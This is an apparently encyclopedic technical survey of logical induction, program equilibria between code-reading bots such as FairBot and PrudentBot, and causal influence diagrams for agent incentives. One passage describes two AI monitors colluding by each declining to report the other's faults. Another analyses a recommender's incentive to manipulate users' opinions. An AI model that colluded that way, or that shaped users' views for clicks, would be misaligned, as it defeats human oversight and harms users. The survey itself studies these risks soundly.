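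Logical inductors can price theorems close to 1 before anyone has proved them. This property is more distinctive than having sensible limits, which many computable methods have. For example, a program could price every sentence at 0 and change the price to 1 when it finds a proof. With a logical inductor, if an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, and so on, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs take to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones. Levine suggests that an agent meeting an unfamiliar program could price the sentence "this program will cooperate" before it has a proof either way.

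Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of π at positions that grow so fast with n that nobody could compute the nth of these digits by day n. Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no method based on efficient computation and the market's prices can pick out a subsequence where 7 is more or less common. Then the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is a 7" tends to 10 cents. The prices for the ten possible values of a digit sum to nearly $1. After the deductive process settles a digit, the price for its correct value goes to $1 and the other nine go to $0.

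Calibration needs a similar condition. If the market prices infinitely many sentences in an efficiently generated sequence near 80 cents, and the fraction of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. This theorem applies to sentences that the theory can prove or refute. The fraction may not converge, however. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block is assigned its own distant digit of π. All the sentences in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but the prices will look badly calibrated after a long block of true sentences. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the fraction comes close to the price infinitely often.

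Since the market is a program, arithmetic can express claims about its prices. One such claim is that the price of φ_n on day n lies inside a given interval. The market's day-n price for this claim tends to 1 as n grows if the price of φ_n is inside the interval by at least a small margin, and to 0 if it is outside by at least that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero, but the theorem does not cover prices within the margin of an endpoint. This property is a computable approximation to the probabilistic reflection principle.

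Let χ_n be a self-referential sentence equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) is below 50 cents". Just as a reflective agent must give the sentence H a probability of ½, the market's price for χ_n must tend to 50 cents, or traders could profit by buying or selling it. The price can still fall slightly above or below 50 cents without giving any continuous strategy a reliable profit.

Two further theorems relate today's prices to later ones. The first is that today's price for φ_n is close to today's expected value of its price on a chosen later day. The second is that the market's probability that φ_n is true and its later price is above p is at least about p times its probability that the later price is above p. If the market gives probability 0.5 to a later price above 90 cents, it must give at least about 0.45 to that happening and φ_n being true. This is a precise sense in which a logical inductor trusts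 its later prices. The second theorem's guarantee is weak for events to which the market gives almost no probability, and it does not cover a successor that computes its prices differently.

Gödel's second theorem still limits the prices. If PA is consistent, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. But PA does not prove its own consistency, so the limiting price of the general statement is below 1, even though the limiting price of every instance is 1. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that rules this out, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with coherent limiting beliefs can satisfy it.

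### Slow convergence and the 2026 results

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the algorithm, called it inefficient. Each day the algorithm searches by brute force for prices that satisfy a growing collection of traders. Defining efficiency more strictly, for instance by limiting traders to quadratic time, would make the inductor faster, but it would detect fewer patterns. The algorithm also cannot direct its effort towards a question that matters for a decision, such as one particular digit of π.

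A more basic problem is that the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days and still have a logical inductor. For example, it could price every sentence at 0 on day 23. We therefore can't tell from a finite record of prices whether a market satisfies the criterion, and knowing that it does doesn't guarantee anything about its prices tomorrow.

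*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* helps explain why one cannot replace the long-run guarantees with perfect prices now. It proves that no program can compute a coherent probability function for PA, reflective or not, to any desired accuracy. Nor can a program produce lower bounds that converge to all the probabilities. A lower bound on the probability of ¬φ gives an upper bound on that of φ, so these bounds would be enough to compute the function.

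The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute the probabilities. It could then go through all sentences in order and choose each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of its choices above zero. One of the two options always works, and the program could find it by calculating more accurately until a probability was clearly positive. The program could therefore list all the sentences of a consistent theory that includes PA and decides every sentence. Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out any such list.

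The paper does not discuss logical inductors, but its theorem does not conflict with the criterion. A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable, but they need not give every theorem probability 1. The limiting prices do give every theorem probability 1, but they are only limit-computable, and the paper proves that some functions of the kind it considers are limit-computable.

However, the theorem rules out a general way to tell when a logical inductor's prices have settled. If a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit, it could compute the limiting prices. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* argues that limit-computable probabilities are useless to finite reasoners because no stage of the calculation shows how close the current values are to the limit. This objection partly applies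 to logical induction too. But the logical induction criterion also constrains the price of the nth sentence on day n, often long before a proof is found, whereas limit-computability alone does not constrain the prices on any given day.

### Bayesian logical induction

A logical inductor's poor early prices are a particular problem for updateless decision theory, which uses an agent's prior to choose its policy. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that these early beliefs can be almost anything, so a policy that looks best under them may be arbitrary.

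The theory also needs a set of possible observations, each with a probability, but it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's complete list of prices. But on any day the algorithm gives real prices to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any of them. So the inductor has no meaningful price for the claim that its beliefs will take a particular form, which is the probability the theory needs.

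Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, an unpublished construction that Demski and colleagues describe, addresses this size problem. It starts with a logical inductor whose daily prices obey the probability rules for propositional logic. Each day, it counts a sentence as small if some trader buys or sells it, and as large otherwise. Since no trader uses the prices of the large sentences, the construction can change those prices without violating the criterion. It sets them so that each change in the inductor's beliefs is an ordinary Bayesian update on an observation.

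Such an update has to satisfy an averaging rule, which says that today's price must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose φ costs 50 cents today, and tomorrow's price list will have it at either 80 or 30 cents. Today's probabilities for the two lists must then be 0.4 and 0.6, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. An ordinary logical inductor satisfies the corresponding rule for its expected later prices only approximately, with an error that approaches zero over time.

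The construction gives updateless decision theory a set of observations, but it does not make the agent's early beliefs good. Demski and colleagues say the agent must also extend its beliefs sensibly from small sentences to large ones. For instance, if it gives a high probability to "every number has this property", it should give at least as high a probability to the claim that some enormous number has it. They conjecture that conditions like this would make a version of the decision theory work, but have not proved it.

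## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

A logical inductor could assign a probability to the claim that another program will cooperate. An agent that can read the program's source code may be able to prove the claim, which changes the possible outcomes of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

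Now suppose each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the corresponding payoffs. A program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz defined in 2004, is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by changing only their own program. Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, are still an equilibrium, but there are now others in which both players cooperate.

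The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1. This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on the exact text of the program. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result, but two such programs would run each other forever.

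### FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

To see what two FairBots do, suppose that different people wrote them, so their code differs. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". From the code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of A ∧ B would yield a proof of each part, so PA also proves

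□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets at most 1, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this match without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. They expected both searches to fail, because each program seems to need the other to move first. Mutual defection would be consistent with the idea of the programs, but FairBot's rule leads to cooperation because it cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") does the opposite and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same argument, two CupodBots defect against each other.

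Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA+1 cooperates with one using PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. But the second FairBot can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The second FairBot's unsound theory proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates, but the opponent finds no such proof and defects.

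### PrudentBot, world by world

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital but almost certainly won't, so it formally counts as a cooperating player in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody thinks the person should therefore cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends.

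Their PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Against FairBot, we can compute the outcome in GL. Let p mean that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, f that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and d that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. Since the extra axiom of PA+1 is ¬□⊥, the programs give the equations

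- p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d)
- f ↔ □p
- d ↔ □⊥.

These equations determine p, f and d, so whether each is true at a node of a tree depends only on the length of the longest path above that node. We can therefore use a single chain of worlds. World 0 has nothing above it, and □A is true in world n if A is true in worlds 0 to n − 1. The last column shows PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot, where the condition reduces to □□⊥.

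| World | □⊥ | d | f | p | PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | true | false |
| 3 and beyond | false | false | true | true | false |

In world 0, every sentence that starts with □ is true. In world 1, f is true because p is true in world 0. For p to be true in world 1, ¬□⊥ → ¬d must also hold in world 0, which it does because □⊥ is true there. For p to be true in world 2, the same conditional must also hold in world 1, which it does because d is false there. The truth values of p and f stay the same in all later worlds. Since p and f are true in every world, GL proves them, and PA proves that the two programs cooperate.

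If the values in a column change, the program does whatever the column finally settles on. This is because a sentence that holds from some world onwards follows from the consistency of one of the theories PA, PA+1 and so on, and these theories are consistent. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot.

The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If it used PA for both searches, its second condition would be □¬d, which fails in world 1 and every later world because d is true in world 0. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot, and FairBot would defect in return. PA is too weak here because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because a search fails, and PA cannot prove that any search for a PA proof fails.

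A program of this kind must also check how its opponent acts towards a third program, such as DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program's action depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's action towards it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once PA proves that both opponents cooperate with it, the program cannot distinguish them.

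### Searches that stop

Critch studied a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k symbols, so its search always ends. Later work calls it DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The notation □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Löb's theorem alone does not show that a proof of cooperation fits within this limit.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, published in a journal in 2019, covers all values of k at once. Let φ(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". In the form needed here, the theorem is that if the theory proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all large k, then φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some threshold k̂. Two copies of DupocBot(k) therefore cooperate for every k above k̂.

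The proof can be short because it doesn't reproduce the search step by step. One general statement about all large k has a proof of fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only the length of k written out, about log k binary digits. So as k grows, the budget eventually exceeds the length of the proof. Critch also shows that two different programs cooperate if both have large enough budgets and each cooperates when it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. The limit on proof length must include some extra allowance for the length of the other program's code.

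The theorem does not specify how large k̂ is. Finding its size is part of Levine's open problem about proof lengths. For a specific theory and coding, one must first establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, then use a repaired version of the cooperation argument to calculate k̂. Internal domination most naturally means that the theory itself must prove that the allowed proof length outgrows the length the argument needs. It isn't enough for this to be true, because the argument takes place inside the theory.

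*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what was missing for one concrete theory, S. This theory is PA plus a constant for each of the two actions and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Critch had assumed that the work a theory needs to verify one of its own proofs is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that S can prove this bound itself. The weaker bound suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs much shorter than k. This establishes that k̂ exists for S without further assumptions, but the paper does not compute it.

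### Payor's lemma

The resource-intensive step in the bounded proof is the counterpart of the derivability condition D3, □φ → □□φ. A lemma named after James Payor can be used to prove cooperation without D3 or a self-referential sentence.

Payor's lemma: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis.
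4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), by D1 from line 4.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

To use the lemma, let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it finds a proof of □x → x. If such a proof exists, both programs find it and cooperate. This satisfies the lemma's hypothesis, so both programs do cooperate. In PA, this rule is equivalent to searching for a proof of x, because the internal form of Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. The programs are therefore unexploitable if PA is sound. The lemma does not replace Löb's theorem for FairBot, because FairBot's code gives line 4 directly and does not give line 3.

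The lemma also works when □ means "has probability at least 0.9", a case where Löb's theorem fails. Line 2 then needs only the rule that y is at least as probable as x whenever "x implies y" is a theorem, and line 5 needs theorems to have probability 1. The theory of self-referential probability that Cieśliński and colleagues proved consistent meets both requirements. Two programs could therefore provably cooperate on the basis of high probability, although neither would be safe from an opponent if its probabilities about that opponent were wrong.

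### DupocBot against CupodBot

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked what happens when DupocBot(k) plays CupodBot(k). DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Löb's theorem does not apply directly, because a program that found its proof would not take the action the other is trying to prove it takes.

Duclaux and colleagues answer the question for S by swapping the two actions. S treats its action constants symmetrically, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in DupocBot's code, including in the sentence it tries to prove, gives CupodBot. So whichever action DupocBot plays against CupodBot, CupodBot plays the other one against DupocBot. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot be the one that cooperates. It therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates,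 for every k.

Both searches fail in this match, even though the statements they are meant to prove are true. The result also depends on the symmetry of S. In a theory where sentences about one action had shorter proofs than sentences about the other, swapping the actions could turn a successful search into a failed one.

### Proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean 4, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Readers do not have to trust the models, because the kernel accepts only valid proofs. But the kernel does not check whether a definition expresses what its author meant, so readers still have to check the ten definitions on which the results rest. They also have to rely on an existing library of formalised logic.

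The project considered all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself, and settled 69. The other nine depend on how short a proof S can give that a search has failed. Such a proof cannot always fit within the length limit of the search itself. One example is a program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does.

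The nine pairings are related to an open question about the length of consistency proofs. For each n, S can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, since this is a finite check. Logicians know that the shortest proof of this statement has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but they don't know whether there is a proof of about n symbols. If a search in any of the nine pairings succeeds, then such a proof exists.

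PrudentBot's success also depends on whether the required proofs fit within its search budget. When both of its searches have the same budget k, it may be unable to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot. It would then defect against DupocBot and even against a copy of itself. If the proofs fit, it cooperates with both. Barasz and colleagues said that their theorems carry over to bounded programs "with the right parameters". The natural candidate is a much larger budget for the second search, but this loses the simplicity of a single limit.

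### Partial information

Real agents rarely have each other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a probability distribution over eight possible opponents, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The distribution favours programs similar to the actual opponent, either in how they act against the eight programs or in the structure of their code. The transparency level t is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the distribution removes. A program with caution α cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α.

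They varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and computed the equilibria for nine levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. These are the lowest levels of t with a fully cooperative equilibrium, for the six caution levels they report:

| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar actions | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
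| Similar code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels. None did below them, and most reached mutual defection instead. For example, with information about actions and α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47, but all the populations cooperated at t = 0.48.

The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that the proofs of failed searches do not fit within the budget, which is still an open question. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. The set of programs is also small and hand-picked, and the distributions never include an opponent outside it.

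A theorem in the same paper shows why the kind of information matters. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, the pure program equilibria have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, however much the players learn about other features of the code. For instance, testing an opponent on sample inputs cannot support cooperation if the opponent can recognise the real game and defect only there.

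### Simulation and learned parameters

A program can avoid the endless loop of mutual simulation without using proofs. The ε-grounded FairBot, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs play each other, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so with ε = 0.1 the chain averages ten levels. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that action, so both players cooperate.

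This program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it is slightly exploitable. With the payoffs above, always defecting against it earns 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average. Cooperating earns 2, so cooperation remains the best response as long as ε is at most ½.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that the simulating program also cooperates with DupocBot. If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, DupocBot cooperates, and then the simulator does too, whether it acts at random or copies DupocBot. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot must be modified to cooperate with the simulator, because the simulator does not defect against DefectBot with certainty. If PrudentBot requires only a proof that the simulator defects against DefectBot with probability at least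 θ, the two cooperate when θ is at most 1 − ε. Programmers can therefore choose different methods and still achieve cooperation, whereas two slightly different CliqueBots do not cooperate.

Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have characterised the equilibria that simulation-based programs can reach. According to Levine, proponents consider simulation more robust than the Löbian approach. It can still take a lot of computation, since simulating DupocBot means carrying out its proof search.

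Neither method suits a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers rather than readable instructions. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable parameters. In its simplest model, player 1 has parameter θ₁ and cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ increases from 0 to 1 and σ(0) = ½. Player 2 has parameter θ₂ and cooperates with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter.

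Suppose both parameters start near 0, and player 1 raises θ₁ slightly. Player 1's probability of cooperating rises by a small amount q, which lowers its expected payoff by q with the payoffs above. The other player's probability of cooperating rises by γq, which raises player 1's expected payoff by 2γq. Selfish learning by small steps therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above ½ and towards defection if it is below. Todorov and colleagues derive this threshold for symmetric two-action games in general, and simulations of four games agree closely with it.

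The experimenter fixes the coupling γ in this model, so a player cannot choose to ignore the other's parameter. The model assumes a conditional response that FairBot has to achieve by proof. When Todorov and colleagues let neural versions also learn the coupling, those that started with strong coupling reached high payoffs, but those that started with none did not do so reliably.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write each agent's policy as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and revises its own agent's code in response. This avoids the computation needed for exact proofs, but the model may misread the code, so the method does not provide FairBot's guarantee.

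### Choosing an equilibrium, and who benefits

Cooperation can be a program equilibrium without being the expected result, since DefectBot against DefectBot is also an equilibrium in every version of the game. No program is best against all opponents, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the code. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot.

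Simulated populations offer some evidence about which equilibrium to expect. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with full transparency, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in each. After they added two programs designed to defect against DupocBot or CupodBot by name, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. But these figures come from random mixtures of a small set of programs, and the designers of real systems would not choose at random.

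The prisoner's dilemma also has only one outcome that is better for both players than mutual defection. In a game with several such outcomes, two programs may each be able to prove that agreement is possible and still disagree about which outcome to choose. Barasz and colleagues say that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn such games into bargaining problems but don't solve those problems.

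Cooperation between programs can harm the people they work for. Suppose two AI systems check each other's work, and each would gain by reporting the other's faults, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion. The theorems still apply, because the proofs don't depend on how the outcome affects anyone outside the game. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control what such systems can learn about each other. But less transparency would also make it harder for the systems to keep agreements that people want.

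Levine describes a different proposal by Oesterheld and Conitzer, in which the people who deploy the agents change the available actions and incentives. They look for changes that leave none of these people worse off than if each had told their agent to play the original game well, and that work without anyone having to predict how the agents will play.

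## Causal models of agents

Alignment researchers use structural causal models, in the form Judea Pearl gave them, to define agents and to work out what an agent has reason to influence. These models describe mathematically what happens in experiments where researchers change one part of a system's surroundings and watch what else changes. Anyone who has a program's source code can work out what it would do in situations that never arise, but researchers need such experiments to find this out for an animal or a trained neural network.

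### Observing and intervening

A structural causal model has exogenous variables, which represent chance and other outside factors, and endogenous variables, which the model explains. It specifies a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from an exogenous variable and from other endogenous variables, called its parents. The causal graph has an arrow to each endogenous variable from each of its parents. The graphs here have no cycles unless stated otherwise. The intervention do(A = a) replaces A's equation with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged.

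In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) describe an AI agent that repeatedly sees a payment update followed by a shipment. Suppose a hidden variable U is 1 when the item is in stock, which happens half the time. The payment update A and the shipment X each copy U, but each independently has a 10% chance of error. Neither affects the other, so the causal graph is A ← U → X.

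If the agent observes a payment update, the item is in stock with probability 0.9. The probability of a shipment is therefore

P(X = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the agent makes the update itself, A no longer depends on U, so the update is not evidence about stock. Then P(X = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5. In general, the probability of a complete outcome is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. An intervention removes the factors for the variables it sets.

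More observations would only make the agent more confident in 0.82. Song and Cai prove that when a hidden common cause of this kind is present, even a predictor that fits the observations perfectly still has a positive error under intervention. In the example, the extra squared error is 0.32², or about 0.1.

### A logic of interventions

In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2000) gave a formal language for statements about interventions. Its basic formula [Y ← y](X = x) means that X would be x if one set Y to y. Such formulas can be combined with "and", "or" and "not".

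*A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) gives an example in which an automated system shows an alarm (A = 1) but leaves the human operator too little time to respond (T = 0). The operator aborts the process if and only if there is an alarm and enough time, so H = A ∧ T. A bad outcome B occurs unless the operator aborts. In this case the operator does not abort (H = 0) and the bad outcome occurs (B = 1). The formula [T ← 1](B = 0) is true, because with enough time the operator would have aborted.

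These are the main axioms for models without cycles:

- Effectiveness: a variable has the value one sets it to, so [H ← 1](H = 1).
- Composition: if setting T to 1 already makes H equal 1, then also setting H to 1 changes nothing else.
- Recursiveness: influence never runs in a circle. If T affects H and H affects B, then B does not affect T.
- Uniqueness: after any intervention, each variable has exactly one value.

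Models with feedback need another axiom, reversibility. Suppose that setting Y to y makes W equal w, that setting W to w makes Y equal y, and that all other variables have the same values in both cases. Then Y = y and W = w can also occur together when nobody sets either variable. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) notes that reversibility follows from the other axioms in models without cycles. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) credits effectiveness, composition and reversibility to a 1998 paper by David Galles and Pearl.

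Halpern proved that his full axiom systems are sound and complete, meaning that for a given finite list of variables and values, they prove exactly the formulas that are true in every causal model of the relevant class. The operator [Y ← y] obeys the same distribution principle as □ in provability logic. But in a model without cycles, an intervention has a single result, so either [Y ← y]φ or [Y ← y]¬φ is true, whereas Peano arithmetic may prove neither φ nor ¬φ.

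Completeness concerns the formulas that are true in all causal models, so the axioms do not determine which model describes a given system. They also do not restrict who could carry out an intervention. In the alarm example, [H ← 1](B = 0) is true even though the operator had no time to act, so its truth does not show that the operator could have prevented the outcome. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore count an alternative as available only if the agent could reach it through a sequence of actions that are permitted and within its resources. Deciding whether such a sequence exists within a bounded number of steps is NP-complete.

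### Influence diagrams and incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which add decision and utility nodes to a causal graph. The arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes when it makes that decision. The agent tries to choose a policy that maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes. Decision nodes have no equations until the agent chooses a policy, after which the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model.

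An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a way to obtain utility. Formally, let U be the total utility and U_{X_d} the utility when X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision still has all its other effects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which the expected values of U and U_{X_d} differ.

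Suppose a recommender system chooses posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect the clicks. The optimal policy shows provocative posts, which make the user angrier and get 60 clicks per hundred posts. If the user saw the same posts but had the opinions that neutral posts would have produced, the clicks would fall to 45. The difference of 15 arises only through the user's opinions, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on them.

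Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path posts → opinions → clicks meets this condition. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads from the posts to them, so the recommender has no such incentive on them. "Admits" means that some choice of equations for the diagram produces the incentive. The test can therefore rule out an incentive without any numbers, but it cannot show that one is present or how strong it is.

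They also define a response incentive, which exists on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it. A designer may want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button. A university that predicts applicants' grades would not want its predictor to have one on race, but one can arise if race affects which school a student attends and the predictor uses the school as an input. Removing that input removes the incentive.

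For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest a different objective, in which the system gets utility from the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user instead of from real clicks. In the new diagram, no path from posts to utility passes through the user's opinions. They add that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. The diagram does not show whether the model meets this requirement.

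### Agents as systems that adapt

In an influence diagram, the modeller specifies which nodes are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to identify them by experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe has the right shape to stop the water, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. By the same test, neither is the coin that counts in STIT logic as bringing about its own landing.

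To make the definition exact, they give every variable V a mechanism variable Ṽ, which describes how V depends on its parents. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will choose left. The mechanism for the cheese therefore influences the mechanism for the mouse's choice.

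The mouse also adapts to how slippery the ice is, but only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If position made no difference to that, it would stop adapting. This separates means from goals. A variable W counts as a utility, and V as a decision, if two conditions hold:

- V's mechanism responds to changes in W's mechanism even after the experimenter cuts W's effects on its children.
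- The response disappears when the experimenter cuts V's effects on its own children.

Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature drops, the thermostat still switches the device on, and the room gets colder. The thermostat is not an agent, because its rule does not adapt to the change. But if its designer had known about the change, she would have built it to do the opposite, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. However, a user can describe a changed environment in a language model's prompt, and if the model then acts differently without retraining, it seems to qualify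 as an agent on its own.

Mechanism variables also reveal a problem with the redesigned recommender. If developers trained the click model on past users' behaviour, a change in how posts influence people would change the click model, and training would produce a different recommender. The system therefore adapts to how it influences people, even though its diagram has no path through their opinions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if the mechanisms of non-decision variables do not depend on other mechanisms.

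They prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram from a complete set of experiments, under several assumptions. The strongest is that agents respond optimally to every intervention, so the procedure may miss a system that pursues a goal poorly. It can also miscount the agents in a group. It treats a robot and a human that share one utility as a single agent, and it doesn't detect an agent that can affect its utility only by changing how another agent will respond.

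### What a robust agent's policy reveals

Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system adapts, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what follows if it adapts well. The agent makes one decision in an environment with finitely many variables, and it knows which intervention is in force. Its regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, is at most δ under each of a large set of interventions.

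The set contains all local interventions on all environment variables, including ones the agent cannot observe. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as a constant or the opposite bit. The set also contains interventions that hide some of the agent's observations, and random mixtures of interventions. The experimenter knows the utility function, and the best policy must depend on the environment.

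We can recover the agent's model by finding the points at which its decision changes. Suppose a disease has two forms, Y = 0 and Y = 1, each with its own treatment. A doctor cannot see which form a patient has, and scores 1 for the right treatment and 0 for the wrong one. A drug X, taken earlier, may affect Y, and nothing else affects both X and Y.

1. With probability α the patient takes the drug, and otherwise an intervention sets the form to 0. If the drug leads to form 1 with probability q, the total probability of form 1 is αq. An optimal doctor changes to the second treatment when αq passes one half. A change at α = 0.625 therefore means that q = 0.8.
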